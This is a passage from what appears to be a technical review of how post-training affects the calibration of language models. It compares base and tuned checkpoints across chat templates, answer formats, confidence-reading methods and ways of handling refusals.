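These are averages over the six tuned models on MMLU. Confidence was significantly higher in the assistant's turn in all 18 combinations of model and method, and ECE was significantly higher in 15. The average differences had the same sign on GSM8K, TruthfulQA and a version of MMLU without listed options. For GPT-5.2, the only closed model in the study, confidence was 0.076 higher under P(True) and 0.222 higher with verbal labels.

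This largely explains why the template had no consistent effect under P(True), where the templated prompts had put the answer in the assistant's turn. When the answer is in the user's turn instead, all six models have lower ECE with the template than on plain text, with a mean of 0.190 compared with 0.272. So the template can make these models look either worse or better calibrated, depending on where the researcher puts the answer.

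It is less clear that the bias concerns ownership. The researchers wrote all four options into the model's turn, and the model would have chosen at most one of them itself. The prompts also refer to "your answer" in one version and "the answer" in the other. Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues argue that the result contrasts with sycophancy, because a sycophantic model should be more confident in the user's answer. But the user in this experiment displays an answer without claiming to believe it, so there is no user opinion for the model to agree with.

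The gain in calibration may also come simply from lower confidence overall. The four confidences for a question should add up to 100%, but their total averaged between 198% and 315%, depending on the method, with answers in the assistant's turn, and between 135% and 243% with answers in the user's. Exactly a quarter of the options are right, and ECE can't be smaller than the gap between mean confidence and accuracy, so these totals imply an ECE of at least 0.25 to 0.54 in the assistant's turn and 0.09 to 0.36 in the user's. Almost any general drop in confidence would therefore have reduced ECE, even if the model became no better at telling right answers from wrong ones.

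A cleaner manipulation supports the same conclusion. In *How Overconfidence in Initial Choices and Underconfidence Under Criticism Modulate Change of Mind*, Kumaran, Fleming and colleagues (2025) asked Gemma 3 12B two-option questions about city latitudes, then asked for a final answer. The second prompt either displayed the model's first answer or replaced it with "xx". Displaying the first answer raised the model's confidence in it by 0.21. When the prompt offered no outside advice, the model was overconfident by 0.210 with its answer visible and by 0.001 with it hidden.

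Simple copying doesn't seem to explain this. On a very easy task, the model abandoned the displayed answer 8.8% of the time when that answer was its own, but 74.5% of the time when Kumaran and colleagues had replaced its correct first answer with a wrong one. However, this experiment compares a visible answer with a hidden one, so it can't show whether the same answer would have raised confidence less if someone else had given it.

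### The base model in the template

Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues didn't run the base models with the chat template, so we can't tell how much training changed calibration under the template, or whether the template alone affects calibration in the base models.

Yao, Parihar and colleagues (2026), in *Locating Sycophancy Across Training Stages in Open Language Models*, ran every checkpoint both in plain text and inside the chat template, with the same wording and the same final "Answer:". Instead of ECE, they report a model's lead, the difference in log-probability (in logits) between its top answer letter and the runner-up. The template moved the median lead of most base models by less than half a logit. The exception was Llama 3.1 8B, whose lead fell by up to 1.3 logits. The template raised the lead of the tuned version of Llama on MMLU from 5.0 to 5.9. Since the template shifted the base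 and tuned versions in opposite directions, training probably has a larger effect on Llama's confidence inside the template than in plain text.

The template had a larger effect on other tuned models. Mistral's lead rose from 5–8 logits on plain text to 14–16 in the template, and Qwen2.5's rose from 7–10 to 11–12, with the ranges covering different datasets. These increases matter less for calibration than their size suggests, because a lead of 5 logits between two options already means 99.3% confidence, and another ten can add less than a percentage point. These leads are medians, however, and the template may change confidence more on questions where the lead is small.

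Base models also differ in whether they can use a chat template. *Steering grids for sparse-autoencoder features* (2026) reports that the base version of Qwen3-1.7B produced gibberish on chat-formatted prompts. According to *Prompt-agnostic Language Models* (2026), the larger Qwen3-8B follows its template as a base model, whereas Llama 3.1 8B didn't follow one until the researchers also trained its output layer.

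The choice of template matters too. In *Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training* (2025), the base model Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B averaged 33.1% on five math benchmarks with no template, 24.2% with Qwen's own template and 7.9% with the one used for DeepSeek's R1. Poor calibration under a template that lowers accuracy this much might only mean that the model can't interpret its input.

Completing a prompt that ends in "Answer:" with a single letter is much easier for a base model than writing out a solution. In the test by Yao and colleagues, most base models wrote a letter nearly every time. Mistral's base model failed to do so on 9.9% of MMLU prompts with the chat template and 4.9% in plain text.

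For an example of the full design at scale, we have to look at a different question. *Alignment Makes Language Models Normative, Not Descriptive* (Shapira, Tennenholtz and Reichart, 2026) compared 120 pairs of base and tuned models on predicting what people did in bargaining and other repeated games. With each model in its native format, the base model predicted better in 213 of 235 valid comparisons, a ratio of 9.7 to 1. The ratio was 5.0 to 1 with both models on plain text and 5.3 to 1 with both in the chat template. The base models' advantage therefore remains when both models get the same format, but the native-format comparison exaggerated it.

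Shapira and colleagues dropped any pair in which either model put less than 80% of its probability on the permitted answers. The comparison inside the template therefore leaves out base models that fell below this threshold when given the template, and the native and same-prompt ratios may be based on different sets of pairs.

### What a same-prompt contrast can and cannot establish

If two checkpoints assign different probabilities after the same sequence of tokens, the difference must come from the weights, because nothing else has changed. This conclusion applies only to that prompt.

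On MMLU, restoring the chat template raised ECE in all six tuned models. This is evidence against the main objection, which is that the models' latest training used the template, so their high ECE on plain text might reflect unfamiliar input rather than a lasting change in calibration. If unfamiliar input were inflating ECE, restoring the template should have lowered it. The tuned models also lost only 1.1 points of accuracy on average without the template. The objection is more plausible under P(True), where the template lowered ECE for three of the models.

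Some researchers prefer plain text for every model. *LLM DNA* (2025), which identifies related models from their responses, argues that this makes comparisons fairer. Leaving out the template improved its accuracy by 1–3%, though that is less than the reported spread of four to five points. For calibration, the better choice depends on the claim. Plain text suits a claim about how the model handles ordinary text after training. But people normally use a tuned model in its template, and a plain-text comparison would miss any overconfidence that training produced only when the template is present.

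The format seems to affect the size of a difference more easily than its direction. In *Pairwise Reference Alignment as a Model-Level Ordinal Observable* (2026), tuned Qwen2.5 models agreed with a reference ranking more than their base versions did, both on plain text and in the template. But at two of the model sizes, their probability margins were much larger in the template. A change of template therefore probably threatens claims based on ECE more than those based on AUROC, which ignores the size of the margins.

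The chat template can also affect internal measurements. *The Geometry of Contextual Relations* (2026) describes an edit to a model's activations that is meant to change which fact the model retrieves. In the tuned Qwen2.5-3B, the edit worked 72.2% of the time on plain text and 48.0% of the time in the template. On plain text, the edit had about as strong an effect on the base Qwen models as on the tuned ones.

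*Are You Sure You're Sure?* (Proskurina, Kumar and Komolafe, 2026) reports that tuning raised ECE on MMLU from 0.044 to 0.213 for Qwen2.5-7B, from 0.012 to 0.223 for Mistral-7B and from 0.005 to 0.059 for Llama 3.1 8B. The researchers don't state the prompt format, but they probably used the same prompts for base and tuned models, because they scored all of them with the LM Evaluation Harness, a standard testing program that leaves the chat template off by default. The rise of 0.054 for Llama is close to the 0.051 that Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues found on plain text, and only about half the native difference. The two papers compute ECE differently, so the match is suggestive at best.

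### Why the tuned weights become overconfident

Overconfidence in the weights themselves may arise because the reward models used in RLHF favor it. Leng, Huang and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Taming Overconfidence in LLMs* using RewardBench, a set of response pairs in which one response is labeled as better. They added a line to each response stating a random confidence score, either high (7 to 10) or low (0 to 3) on a scale from 0 to 10.

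ArmoRM, a reward model, scored the same response higher with a high confidence figure than with a low one 97% of the time for good responses and 87% of the time for bad ones. It scored the better response higher in 92% of pairs without confidence figures, but in only 41% when the better response had a low figure and the worse one had a high figure. Models trained with DPO can also score responses. One of them, Tulu 2 DPO 7B, showed a weaker bias, scoring the version with the high figure higher about 60% of the time for both good and bad responses.

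A training experiment supports the causal claim. Leng and colleagues fine-tuned the reward models to favor high confidence on good responses and low confidence on bad ones. They then ran PPO on Llama 3 8B and Mistral 7B and compared the results with runs that used the same prompts but the original reward models. ECE was lower with the corrected reward model in all 24 comparisons, which covered six datasets and two prompting styles. For instance, when Llama answered CommonsenseQA questions directly, ECE was 0.121 with the corrected reward model and 0.222 with the original.

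The evidence that ordinary PPO causes much harm is weaker. Leng and colleagues write that it degrades calibration relative to SFT, but in their results ECE is lower after PPO in 13 of the 24 comparisons. If a model is overconfident in every bin, its accuracy plus its ECE equals its mean confidence. This sum rose in all 24 cases, by about one percentage point on average, so PPO seems to have made the models slightly more confident and often more accurate. Confidence had little room to grow, since the sum was already between 86% and nearly 100% after SFT. The ordinary PPO prompts also didn't ask for a confidence figure, so the reward model's bias had few chances to take effect.

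All of this concerns the confidence a model states in words, while the 13.1-point rise on MMLU concerns token probabilities. A reward model's preference for confident statements doesn't by itself explain why a tuned model assigns 0.99 to the letter B where its base model assigned 0.7. The incentive described earlier, to put all probability on the option most likely to earn a reward, fits that result more directly and would exist even if the reward model had no bias toward confident wording.

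## Choosing the answer format and the way confidence is read

Even when two checkpoints are given the same text, a researcher still has to choose what form the answer takes and which number to count as the model's confidence. These choices affect base and tuned checkpoints differently, and some can reverse the sign of a difference between training stages.

### Four ways to read confidence

The most common way to measure confidence is to read the probabilities the model assigns to the option letters. This assumes that the model is about to write one of those letters, which is usually true of tuned models, but base models often need to see a few solved examples first.

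P(True), the self-judgment method described earlier, comes from Kadavath and colleagues and also works for open-ended questions. It depends on the model's ability to judge an answer it is shown. Kadavath and colleagues' base models were well calibrated when the prompt contained solved examples and less so without them, so a prompt with no examples puts base checkpoints at a disadvantage. The models also tended to overrate their own answers, and their judgments improved when the prompt included several of their other attempts at the same question.

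A researcher can also ask the model to state its confidence as a percentage or a phrase such as "very high". This works on closed models because it doesn't require access to probabilities, but it assumes the model has learned to use the scale. Conversations in post-training data probably give more practice at this than web text does, which favors tuned checkpoints.

The last method samples many answers to the same question and counts how often they agree. It assumes that the answers vary because the model is unsure, and that the researcher can tell when two differently worded answers mean the same thing. It tends to favor base models when the answers are short.

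These methods can give very different results for a single checkpoint. Tan, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *BaseCal*, tested three tuned models on MMLU. Their sampling measure was semantic entropy, which captures how widely a model's answers scatter across different meanings. The ECEs were:

| Tuned model | Token probability | P(True) | Stated confidence | Semantic entropy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
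| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.107 | 0.297 | 0.201 | 0.409 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 0.257 | 0.320 | 0.197 | 0.286 |
| OLMo 2 7B | 0.247 | 0.194 | 0.153 | 0.313 |

Llama is by far the best calibrated of the three models by token probability and the worst by semantic entropy. The spread across its row, about 0.30, is larger than most reported differences between training stages.

### Answer mass

Suppose a base model gives "A" a probability of 0.24 and the other three letters 0.02 each. Its answer mass, the total probability on the permitted answer tokens, is 0.30. The remaining 0.70 goes to other continuations, such as spelling out the answer or starting an explanation. The model's confidence in A is 0.24 if read directly, but 0.80 if renormalized, meaning divided by the answer mass.

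This choice can determine which checkpoint looks better. Suppose the base model responds this way to every question, while the tuned model gives its chosen letter a probability of 0.90 and the others 0.03 each, and both are right 70% of the time.

| Checkpoint | Answer mass | Confidence as read | Gap from accuracy | Renormalized confidence | Gap from accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base | 0.30 | 0.24 | 0.46 | 0.80 | 0.10 |
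| Tuned | 0.99 | 0.90 | 0.20 | 0.91 | 0.21 |

With the probabilities as read, post-training seems to have more than halved the calibration error. After renormalizing, it seems to have doubled it.

Renormalizing is usually better for studying what a model knows, but the 0.80 describes only the 30% of cases where the model writes a letter. The model may not favor A as strongly when it answers in words. It is safer to change the prompt until the answer mass is high for every checkpoint, and to report the answer mass either way.

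### Uncertainty about the answer and about the format

An early study of this problem is He, Cui and colleagues (2023), in *Investigating Uncertainty Calibration of Aligned Language Models under the Multiple-Choice Setting*, which He and colleagues presented at a workshop of the 2024 ICLR conference. They split the probability of an answer into two factors:

$$p(\text{answer}) = p(\text{answer} \mid \text{format}) \times p(\text{format})$$

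In the example above, this is 0.80 × 0.30 = 0.24. The 0.80 reflects uncertainty about the answer, and the 0.30 reflects uncertainty about whether to respond with a letter.

He et al. compared base models from the first two Llama generations with tuned versions on seven tasks, without renormalizing probabilities over the answer letters. When the prompt contained no solved examples, the base models put little probability on the letters and looked underconfident. Adding five examples raised that probability and sharply lowered their ECE. Ending the prompt with an opening bracket, so that the model only had to supply the letter in "(A)", had a similar but weaker effect. The tuned models changed little with the examples and stayed overconfident on average. Without examples, the tuned models had lower ECE on some tasks where the base models were underconfident, so a study that used only prompts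 without examples could have concluded that tuning improved calibration.

To find out which kind of uncertainty post-training damages, He and colleagues trained Llama-1 7B on a toy task, choosing the option that matches a word in the question. Some versions taught only the format, for instance by preferring "(A)" to "It's (A)", where the choice is the same. Others taught the choice of letter, or both. They tested every version on MMLU. Training on format alone left confidence and ECE close to those of the base model prompted with solved examples. Training on the choice produced overconfidence under both SFT and DPO, and DPO was worse. One DPO version that trained only the format raised accuracy on the toy task from 70% to 96% while preserving calibration on MMLU.

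Models can therefore learn to answer in letters without becoming overconfident, and formatting does not fully explain the overconfidence of tuned models. But the toy task is unusually easy. Certainty is justified on that task when a model gets every training question right, and the experiment shows that this certainty can carry over to harder questions. Ordinary fine-tuning data may have a weaker effect.

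The same paper followed two real training sequences. Llama-1 7B became more confident after SFT and again after PPO. Mistral 7B's confidence stayed level through SFT and rose sharply with DPO. SFT may therefore preserve calibration in one model but not in another.

### Token spelling, option order and solved examples

Most tokenizers have separate tokens for "D" and for "D" with a space in front. After a prompt that ends in "Answer:", the natural next token is the one with the space. If the researcher puts the space in the prompt, the model has to produce the bare letter. *Mind the Gap* (2025) compared the two conventions on MMLU for 15 models. Four base models in the study have a tuned counterpart, and the rises below are the differences in ECE within each pair.

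| Model | Base, bare letter | Tuned, bare letter | Rise | Base, with space | Tuned, with space | Rise |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.026 | 0.042 | 0.016 | 0.005 | 0.038 | 0.033 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 0.015 | 0.039 | 0.024 | 0.012 | 0.049 | 0.037 |
| Gemma 3 4B | 0.074 | 0.203 | 0.129 | 0.017 | 0.204 | 0.186 |
| Mistral 7B | 0.014 | 0.128 | 0.114 | 0.005 | 0.120 | 0.115 |

The tuned model has the higher ECE in all four pairs under both conventions, so spelling doesn't explain the effect of tuning, although it does change the size of the effect. Reading the token with the space lowers ECE for every base model but changes it little for most tuned models. For Llama 3.1 8B, this doubles the apparent harm from tuning.

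A researcher can avoid choosing one spelling of the answer by adding up the probabilities of all reasonable spellings. *When Should a Language Model Trust Itself?* (2026) does this for a version of P(True), counting variants of "True" and "False" with a leading space or in capitals.

Other changes to the layout matter less, with one exception. For the base version of Llama 3.1 8B, *Mind the Gap* gives these results for the token with the space:

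| Prompt | Accuracy | ECE |
|---|---|---|
| Standard, no examples | 63.9% | 0.005 |
| Options in other orders, averaged | 63.4% | 0.006 |
| Options numbered instead of lettered | 62.2% | 0.019 |
| Options listed before the question | 48.0% | 0.027 |
| Five solved examples | 65.8% | 0.004 |
| Reasoning before the answer | 70.1% | 0.038 |

The small effect of option order is an average over a whole test, and it can hide larger effects on single questions. A checkpoint biased toward A will be too confident in A on some questions and not confident enough in the right answer on others. Because the strength of this bias can change with training, it is worth giving every checkpoint each question with the options in several orders, then averaging each option's probability across those orders, whichever letter it has.

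Solved examples help base models more than tuned ones, so the measured gap between them can change when five examples are added to the prompt, even if both models always get identical prompts. The comparison with examples is closer to one of knowledge, because the comparison without them also measures how readily each checkpoint infers the task from the prompt.

### Stated confidence

Proskurina and colleagues measured confidence in two ways on the same three pairs of base and tuned models. They read token probabilities, and they also showed each model its chosen answer and asked for the probability that it was correct. Across three tests, tuning raised the ECE of token probabilities in all nine comparisons, from an average of 0.049 to 0.132. It lowered the ECE of stated confidence in six of the nine, from an average of 0.312 to 0.247.

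The results for Llama 3.1 8B suggest why:

| Test | Base accuracy | Base stated confidence | Base ECE | Tuned accuracy | Tuned stated confidence | Tuned ECE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ARC-Easy | 82.2% | 49.2% | 0.330 | 82.2% | 90.4% | 0.085 |
| CommonsenseQA | 70.8% | 46.8% | 0.240 | 75.9% | 91.1% | 0.159 |
| MMLU | 64.1% | 48.2% | 0.166 | 68.4% | 91.8% | 0.237 |

Both checkpoints' average confidence changes little with the difficulty of the test. It stays just under 50% for the base model and just over 90% for the tuned model, and each model's ECE is close to the gap between its average confidence and its accuracy. If the two models are equally accurate, the tuned model will look better calibrated when that accuracy is above about 70%, the midpoint between their average confidences, and worse when it is below. Such an improvement is not evidence that tuning taught the model to recognize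 its mistakes.

It also matters which answers the model is asked about. Proskurina and colleagues asked only about the chosen answer, whereas Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues asked about all four options and found that training raised the ECE of stated percentages in all six of their model pairs. A model that gives 90% for everything is tolerably calibrated on its own answers but badly calibrated across all four options, because three-quarters of them are wrong.

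Stated confidence is well regarded because of results from tuned models. *Just Ask for Calibration* (2023) found that stated confidence was better calibrated than token probabilities for several closed models trained with RLHF, but results for Llama-2-70B-Chat were mixed. The paper also found that calibration could be very different when the answer and confidence were requested together rather than in two steps.

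More recent results are less favorable to stated confidence. In *Distilling Self-Consistency into Verbal Confidence* (2026), Gemma 3 4B, before the paper's fine-tuning, gave the highest confidence rating on 97.7% of questions and got 57.2% of them right. The AUROC of its stated confidence was 0.554, barely above chance, while a measure based on its token probabilities reached 0.701. *On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models* (2026) describes earlier work in which the stated confidence of models without confidence training also clustered at a few points on the scale. A report on stated confidence should therefore include its distribution and AUROC.

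### Semantic calibration

Open-ended answers have no option letters whose probabilities can be read as confidence. For these answers, Tan and colleagues' token-probability measure averages the probabilities of all the tokens, so the result depends on the wording. If a model answers "Paris" with a probability of 0.50, its measured confidence is 0.50. If it answers "The capital of France is Paris", with a probability of 0.99 for each of the first five words and 0.50 for the last, its measured confidence is 0.91. A checkpoint that has learned to answer in full sentences can therefore look more confident even if it gives "Paris" the same probability.

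Nakkiran and colleagues avoid this by grouping answers by meaning. They sample 50 answers to a question, and a rule or a second language model sorts them into classes, so that "Paris" and "It's Paris" count as the same answer. If *B* is the function that assigns a class to each answer *z* to question *x*, the model's probability for class *k* is

$$\pi_x(k) = \sum_{z:\,B_x(z)=k} p(z \mid x)$$

The largest of these probabilities is the model's semantic confidence. If 35 of the 50 samples mean Paris, 10 mean Rome and 5 mean Berlin, the estimated semantic confidence is 70%. The model counts as right if its largest class matches the answer key. It is semantically calibrated if it is right on 70% of the questions where its semantic confidence is 70%, and likewise at every other confidence level.

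It isn't obvious why pretraining should produce this, since it scores tokens, not meanings. Nakkiran and colleagues' argument about loss, described at the start, implies that it should whenever the model can easily learn to adjust its confidence in a meaning across all the ways of wording it.

A model writes one token at a time. To make answers that mean Paris less likely, it has to adjust the probability of each possible first word according to how likely that word is to lead to Paris. Nakkiran and colleagues prove that a small added circuit could make this adjustment if the model already had an estimate, at each point in its answer, of the chance of ending with its most likely answer. They conclude that a base model should be calibrated when it can predict the distribution of its own answers before it starts writing, even if it can't identify the correct one.

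This condition is likely to hold for a question about a capital city. It usually fails for a math problem that the model works through in writing, because the model can't predict its final answer before doing the work. The theory therefore predicts calibration for base models that answer directly, but makes no such prediction for base models that reason first or for models trained with RLHF, DPO or RLVR.

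Nakkiran and colleagues tested this in more than 650 evaluations of models with 0.5 to 72 billion parameters, using two sets of math problems and two of trivia questions. The prompts contained five solved examples and elicited a single word or phrase, a full sentence, or a chain of thought (written reasoning followed by an answer). The researchers used chain of thought only for math. With base and instruct models, this makes six configurations:

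| Model | Answer style | Predicted to be calibrated? | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base | Single word or phrase | Yes | Reliably well calibrated |
| Base | Full sentence | Yes | Reliably well calibrated |
| Base | Chain of thought | No | Underconfident |
| Instruct | Single word or phrase | No | Often miscalibrated, usually overconfident |
| Instruct | Full sentence | No | Often miscalibrated, usually overconfident |
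| Instruct | Chain of thought | No | Underconfident on GSM8K, overconfident on harder math |

The third row shows that base models that were calibrated when they answered math problems directly lost their calibration when they reasoned first. If a study compares a base model's direct answers with a tuned model's reasoned ones, it will credit post-training with a change that reasoning alone can produce.

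Base models that reason are underconfident partly because of how the method scores them. Suppose 30 of 50 attempts at each problem reach the right number and the other 20 make scattered mistakes. The most common answer is always right, so accuracy is 100%, but semantic confidence, the share of attempts that agree on that answer, is only 60%. That matches how often a single attempt succeeds, but the method compares it with the accuracy of the majority answer, which produces a gap of 0.40.

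Nakkiran and colleagues tested the proposed mechanism more directly by training a small add-on to predict a model's final answers to GSM8K problems from the question alone. They did this for five sizes of Qwen2.5 base model and all three answer styles. Calibration was good where the add-on predicted the answers well. Both calibration and prediction were poor for chain of thought and for the smallest model answering in sentences. This supports the mechanism fairly strongly, although the experiment covered only one model family and one dataset. The calibration of direct answers didn't depend on the base model's accuracy, unlike in Kadavath and colleagues' multiple-choice tests, where larger models were better calibrated.

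The contrast between base and instruct models is weaker evidence because the instruct prompts contained explicit formatting instructions as well as the solved examples. The Mistral-7B comparison described earlier is more informative because it follows one model through its training stages, and the DPO version was worse calibrated than the base and SFT versions. He et al. found the same pattern in closely related Mistral checkpoints when they read confidence from letter probabilities, so for this lineage the conclusion doesn't depend on the answer format.

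This may not hold for other model families. Tan and colleagues tested OLMo 2 after each training stage on TriviaQA, a set of trivia questions, and found that the model was worse calibrated after every post-training stage, including SFT, than the base model was. They measured confidence using average token probabilities, which are sensitive to wording, so either the model family or the method could explain the difference.

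Tan and colleagues also had the base model assign probabilities to the answers each tuned model wrote. This design deserves wider use in stage comparisons because the answers are identical, so accuracy can't differ. In all 15 combinations of three models and five datasets, the base model's probabilities gave a lower ECE than the tuned model's own. For OLMo 2 on TriviaQA, ECE fell from 0.212 to 0.027. Some of this may be a general drop in confidence, because a base model is likely to assign lower probability to another model's wording than to its own.

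### Sampling temperature and number of samples

Agreement among samples also depends on the sampling temperature. At a temperature of 1, samples follow the model's probabilities. Lower temperatures shift probability toward the most likely tokens, so a 70–30 split between two one-token answers becomes about 80–20 at 0.6. At a temperature of 0, the model always gives the same answer to a given question, so agreement is always 100%. Sampling checkpoints at different temperatures would be enough to create overconfidence in one of them.

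Raising the temperature of tuned models doesn't make the comparison fair either. He et al. looked for the temperature that brought the letter probabilities of Llama-2-Chat 70B closest to those of its base model. The best temperature ranged from 1.25 on a science test to 3.62 on a test of recognizing toxic comments, so no single value undoes the effect of tuning.

An agreement of 0.70 has a standard error of about 0.06 with 50 samples and about 0.13 with 12. Small samples also exaggerate agreement, because which class is largest depends partly on chance. With one sample, agreement is always 100%. This inflates confidence more for checkpoints whose answers vary widely than for those that nearly always give the same answer.

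### Sensitivity to paraphrase

All these readings come from one wording of each question. Cox, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Mapping from Meaning*, tested whether Llama 2 7B and its chat version depend on that wording. They rephrased questions such as "Who was the British Prime Minister after Arthur Balfour?" and took 12 samples per question, either all from one wording or divided among several. They computed uncertainty from how much the answers varied, then used AUROC to measure how well it separated right answers from wrong ones. The paper calls this calibration, but AUROC measures only ranking.

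| Test | Sampling | Base AUROC | Chat AUROC | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TriviaQA | One wording, 12 samples | 0.875 | 0.792 | 0.083 |
| TriviaQA | Six wordings, 2 samples each | 0.881 | 0.836 | 0.045 |
| Natural Questions | One wording, 12 samples | 0.778 | 0.681 | 0.097 |
| Natural Questions | Six wordings, 2 samples each | 0.779 | 0.731 | 0.048 |

The extra wordings improved the chat model enough to close about half of its gap with the base model, which gained almost nothing from them.

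Cox and colleagues also calculated what share of the variation in answers came from differences between wordings. With two wordings and six samples each, the share would be about 17% for a model that ignored the wording. On Natural Questions it was 25.5% for the base model and 32.1% for the chat model, and on TriviaQA it was 34.0% and 38.0%. Cox and colleagues take the chat model's higher shares as evidence that post-training makes the model more dependent on phrasing.

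This share can rise even if the model is no more sensitive to wording. If wordings contribute 2 units of variation and repeated sampling contributes 4, the share is 33%. If tuning makes the model repeat itself more, so that sampling contributes only 3, the share rises to 40% with the effect of wording unchanged. Cox and colleagues sampled both Llama models at a temperature of 0.6, which further reduces the variation from sampling. This objection doesn't apply to the improvement in AUROC, though part of that improvement could come from adding any kind of variety to a model whose samples are nearly identical.

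Other studies disagree about whether instruction tuning makes models more or less sensitive to changes in the prompt. Qin, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating and Explaining Prompt Sensitivity of LLMs Using Interactions*, found that instruct and chat models were less sensitive than base models in a study of 50 open models. They kept the question fixed, made small changes to the text around it, such as "ANSWERS" for "Answers", and measured how much this changed the contributions of different word combinations to the model's score for the right answer. *On the Effect of Instruction Tuning Loss on Generalization* (2025) used an index that covers misspellings, rewordings and format changes. It found that ordinary instruction tuning often made models more sensitive, including Llama-3-8B on every training set.

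Post-training could plausibly make a model less sensitive to changes in layout but more sensitive to changes in the question, which would reconcile Qin and colleagues with Cox and colleagues. No study here tests this directly. *When Does Supervised Fine-Tuning Reduce Instruction Sensitivity?* (2026) describes the effect of SFT as unsettled, partly because estimates depend on the evaluation procedure. A calibration study can address this by using several wordings for every checkpoint and reporting how much the difference between stages varies across them.

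### Which formats can be compared across stages

Measuring confidence one way in the base model and another way in the tuned model can make calibration appear to worsen or improve sharply. For Qwen2.5-7B on MMLU, ECE rose after tuning from 0.044 to 0.213 with Proskurina and colleagues' token probabilities, but fell from 0.408 to 0.298 with stated confidence. Comparing the base model's token probabilities with the tuned model's stated confidence would show ECE rising almost sevenfold, from 0.044 to 0.298. Comparing the base model's stated confidence with the tuned model's token probabilities would show it falling by almost half, from 0.408 to 0.213.

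| Base checkpoint | Tuned checkpoint | Can they be compared? |
|---|---|---|
| Renormalized letter probabilities | The same, with the same spelling and examples | Yes, if answer mass is high for both |
| Letter probabilities as read, no examples | The same | No, because low answer mass looks like low confidence |
| Letter probabilities | Stated percentage | No |
| P(True) | P(True) | Yes, if both judge the same answers with the same examples |
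| Stated percentage | Stated percentage | Only with AUROC and the distribution of figures |
| Average token probability of its own answer | The same | Only if the answers have similar wording |
| Agreement on direct answers | The same, with equal temperature and number of samples | Yes |
| Agreement on direct answers | Agreement after reasoning | No |
| Agreement after reasoning | The same | Yes, but the base model may already be miscalibrated |

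If one checkpoint answers in single words and the other in full sentences, the mismatch matters less when the researcher groups answers by meaning, since the base models Nakkiran and colleagues tested were well calibrated in both styles. The researcher must also compute ECE over the same set of answers for both checkpoints, either only the chosen answer or all the options.

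## Handling refusals, abstentions and unreadable answers

A calibration score requires an answer and a confidence for every question, but for some questions a model gives neither. Coverage is the share of questions to which a model gives a scorable answer. It often changes with training, for different reasons at different stages.

Base models can stray from the expected format. They may continue a question with another question, or answer in a way that a grading script can't parse, which is the generated-text equivalent of low answer mass. Preference-tuned models keep to the format better but sometimes refuse, or hedge so heavily that they give no definite answer. Reasoning models can run out of tokens before they finish. In *AbstentionBench*, Kirichenko, Ibrahim and colleagues (2025) allowed two reasoning models 4,000 tokens of reasoning and then forced a final answer. Among the non-reasoning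 models, 99.8% of complete responses were shorter than that. On some datasets, one of the reasoning models kept reasoning past the cutoff.

The missing answers are rarely a random sample. Hard problems use up the token limit more often than easy ones, and a tuned model is more likely to decline a question it would get wrong. Statisticians call such data "missing not at random", because the chance of observing a value depends on the value itself. *AI-Generated Measurements for Identification and Inference with Missing Data* (2026) points out that estimates from the observed cases alone can then be severely biased. If a researcher drops the missing answers, each checkpoint is scored on a different set of questions, usually without the ones that are hardest for it.

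### How refusals change the calibration gap

Suppose a tuned model answers 800 of 1,000 questions, with 540 right and a mean confidence of 0.75, and refuses the other 200. When forced to answer those, it gets 60 right with a mean confidence of 0.45. The researcher could drop the refusals, use the forced answers, or count every refusal as a wrong answer with zero confidence.

| Treatment of refusals | Accuracy | Mean confidence | Gap | AUROC |
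|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dropped | 0.675 | 0.75 | 0.075 | 0.50 |
| Forced answers | 0.60 | 0.69 | 0.09 | 0.63 |
| Wrong, at zero confidence | 0.54 | 0.60 | 0.06 | 0.72 |

The AUROC figures assume that every answer has exactly its group's mean confidence. Dropping the refusals removes all variation in confidence, so AUROC falls to chance.

Now suppose the base model answers all 1,000 questions with an accuracy of 0.58 and a mean confidence of 0.66, so it is overconfident by 0.08. Tuning then seems to reduce overconfidence slightly if the researcher drops the refusals, reduce it by a quarter if the researcher counts them at zero confidence, and increase it if the researcher uses forced answers.

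Counting refusals at zero confidence is the hardest of these to defend, because a model that refused everything would have no calibration gap and a perfect Brier score. Each refusal has a gap of zero, so the overall gap is the gap on answered questions multiplied by coverage, here 0.8 × 0.075 = 0.06.

### Remedies and what they cost

One remedy is to compare checkpoints only on the questions they all answered. Suppose that on the 800 questions the tuned model answered, the base model's accuracy is 0.64 and its mean confidence is 0.70. Its gap is then 0.06, so tuning raised the gap by 0.015 on these questions. But this comparison leaves out the 200 harder questions, where overconfidence may be worse. The shared set also shrinks as checkpoints are added. If four checkpoints each answered 80% of the questions and their refusals were unrelated, only 41% of the questions would remain.

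Forcing answers lets researchers keep questions that models would otherwise refuse. The simplest way is to tell every checkpoint, on every question, to give its best guess. If only the refused questions included this instruction, some answers would come from a different prompt. Even a uniform instruction changes what the researcher is studying, since users don't normally tell a model to guess. Models will still refuse some questions, and a reasoning model forced to stop early answers from incomplete reasoning.

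*Abstention Is Not Threshold Compliance* (2026) has a design well suited to comparing training stages. It tests 12 checkpoints from Olmo 3, OLMo 2, Tülu 3 and SmolLM3, taken after SFT, after preference tuning and at release, on the same 1,000 short factual questions. One version of the prompt states no scoring rule, another tells the model never to abstain, and others state how much credit an abstention earns. An added line asks for either the answer alone or the words "I abstain", which leaves a grader little to interpret.

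When forced answers aren't available, a researcher can calculate upper and lower bounds on the calibration gap. In the example, the 200 missing answers could all be right at zero confidence or all be wrong at full confidence, so the gap lies between −0.14 and 0.26. Knowing the model's average confidence on those questions (0.45), but not whether its answers would be right, narrows the range to −0.05 to 0.15. Both ranges include the base model's 0.08, so a researcher can't tell from either whether tuning made calibration worse.

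Bounds this wide are common. *Framing the Narrative* (2026) measured how a stated ideology in a biography affects models' answers, and some models' responses were missing more often for some biographies than for others. For one model, restricting the analysis to matching items changed the estimated effect only from 0.615 to 0.579. But the worst-case range for Claude Haiku 5.5 was −0.045 to 1.146, so a small effect in the opposite direction remains possible. Matching can't recover what the missing responses would have contained, and worst-case bounds allow for patterns that hardly anyone would expect.

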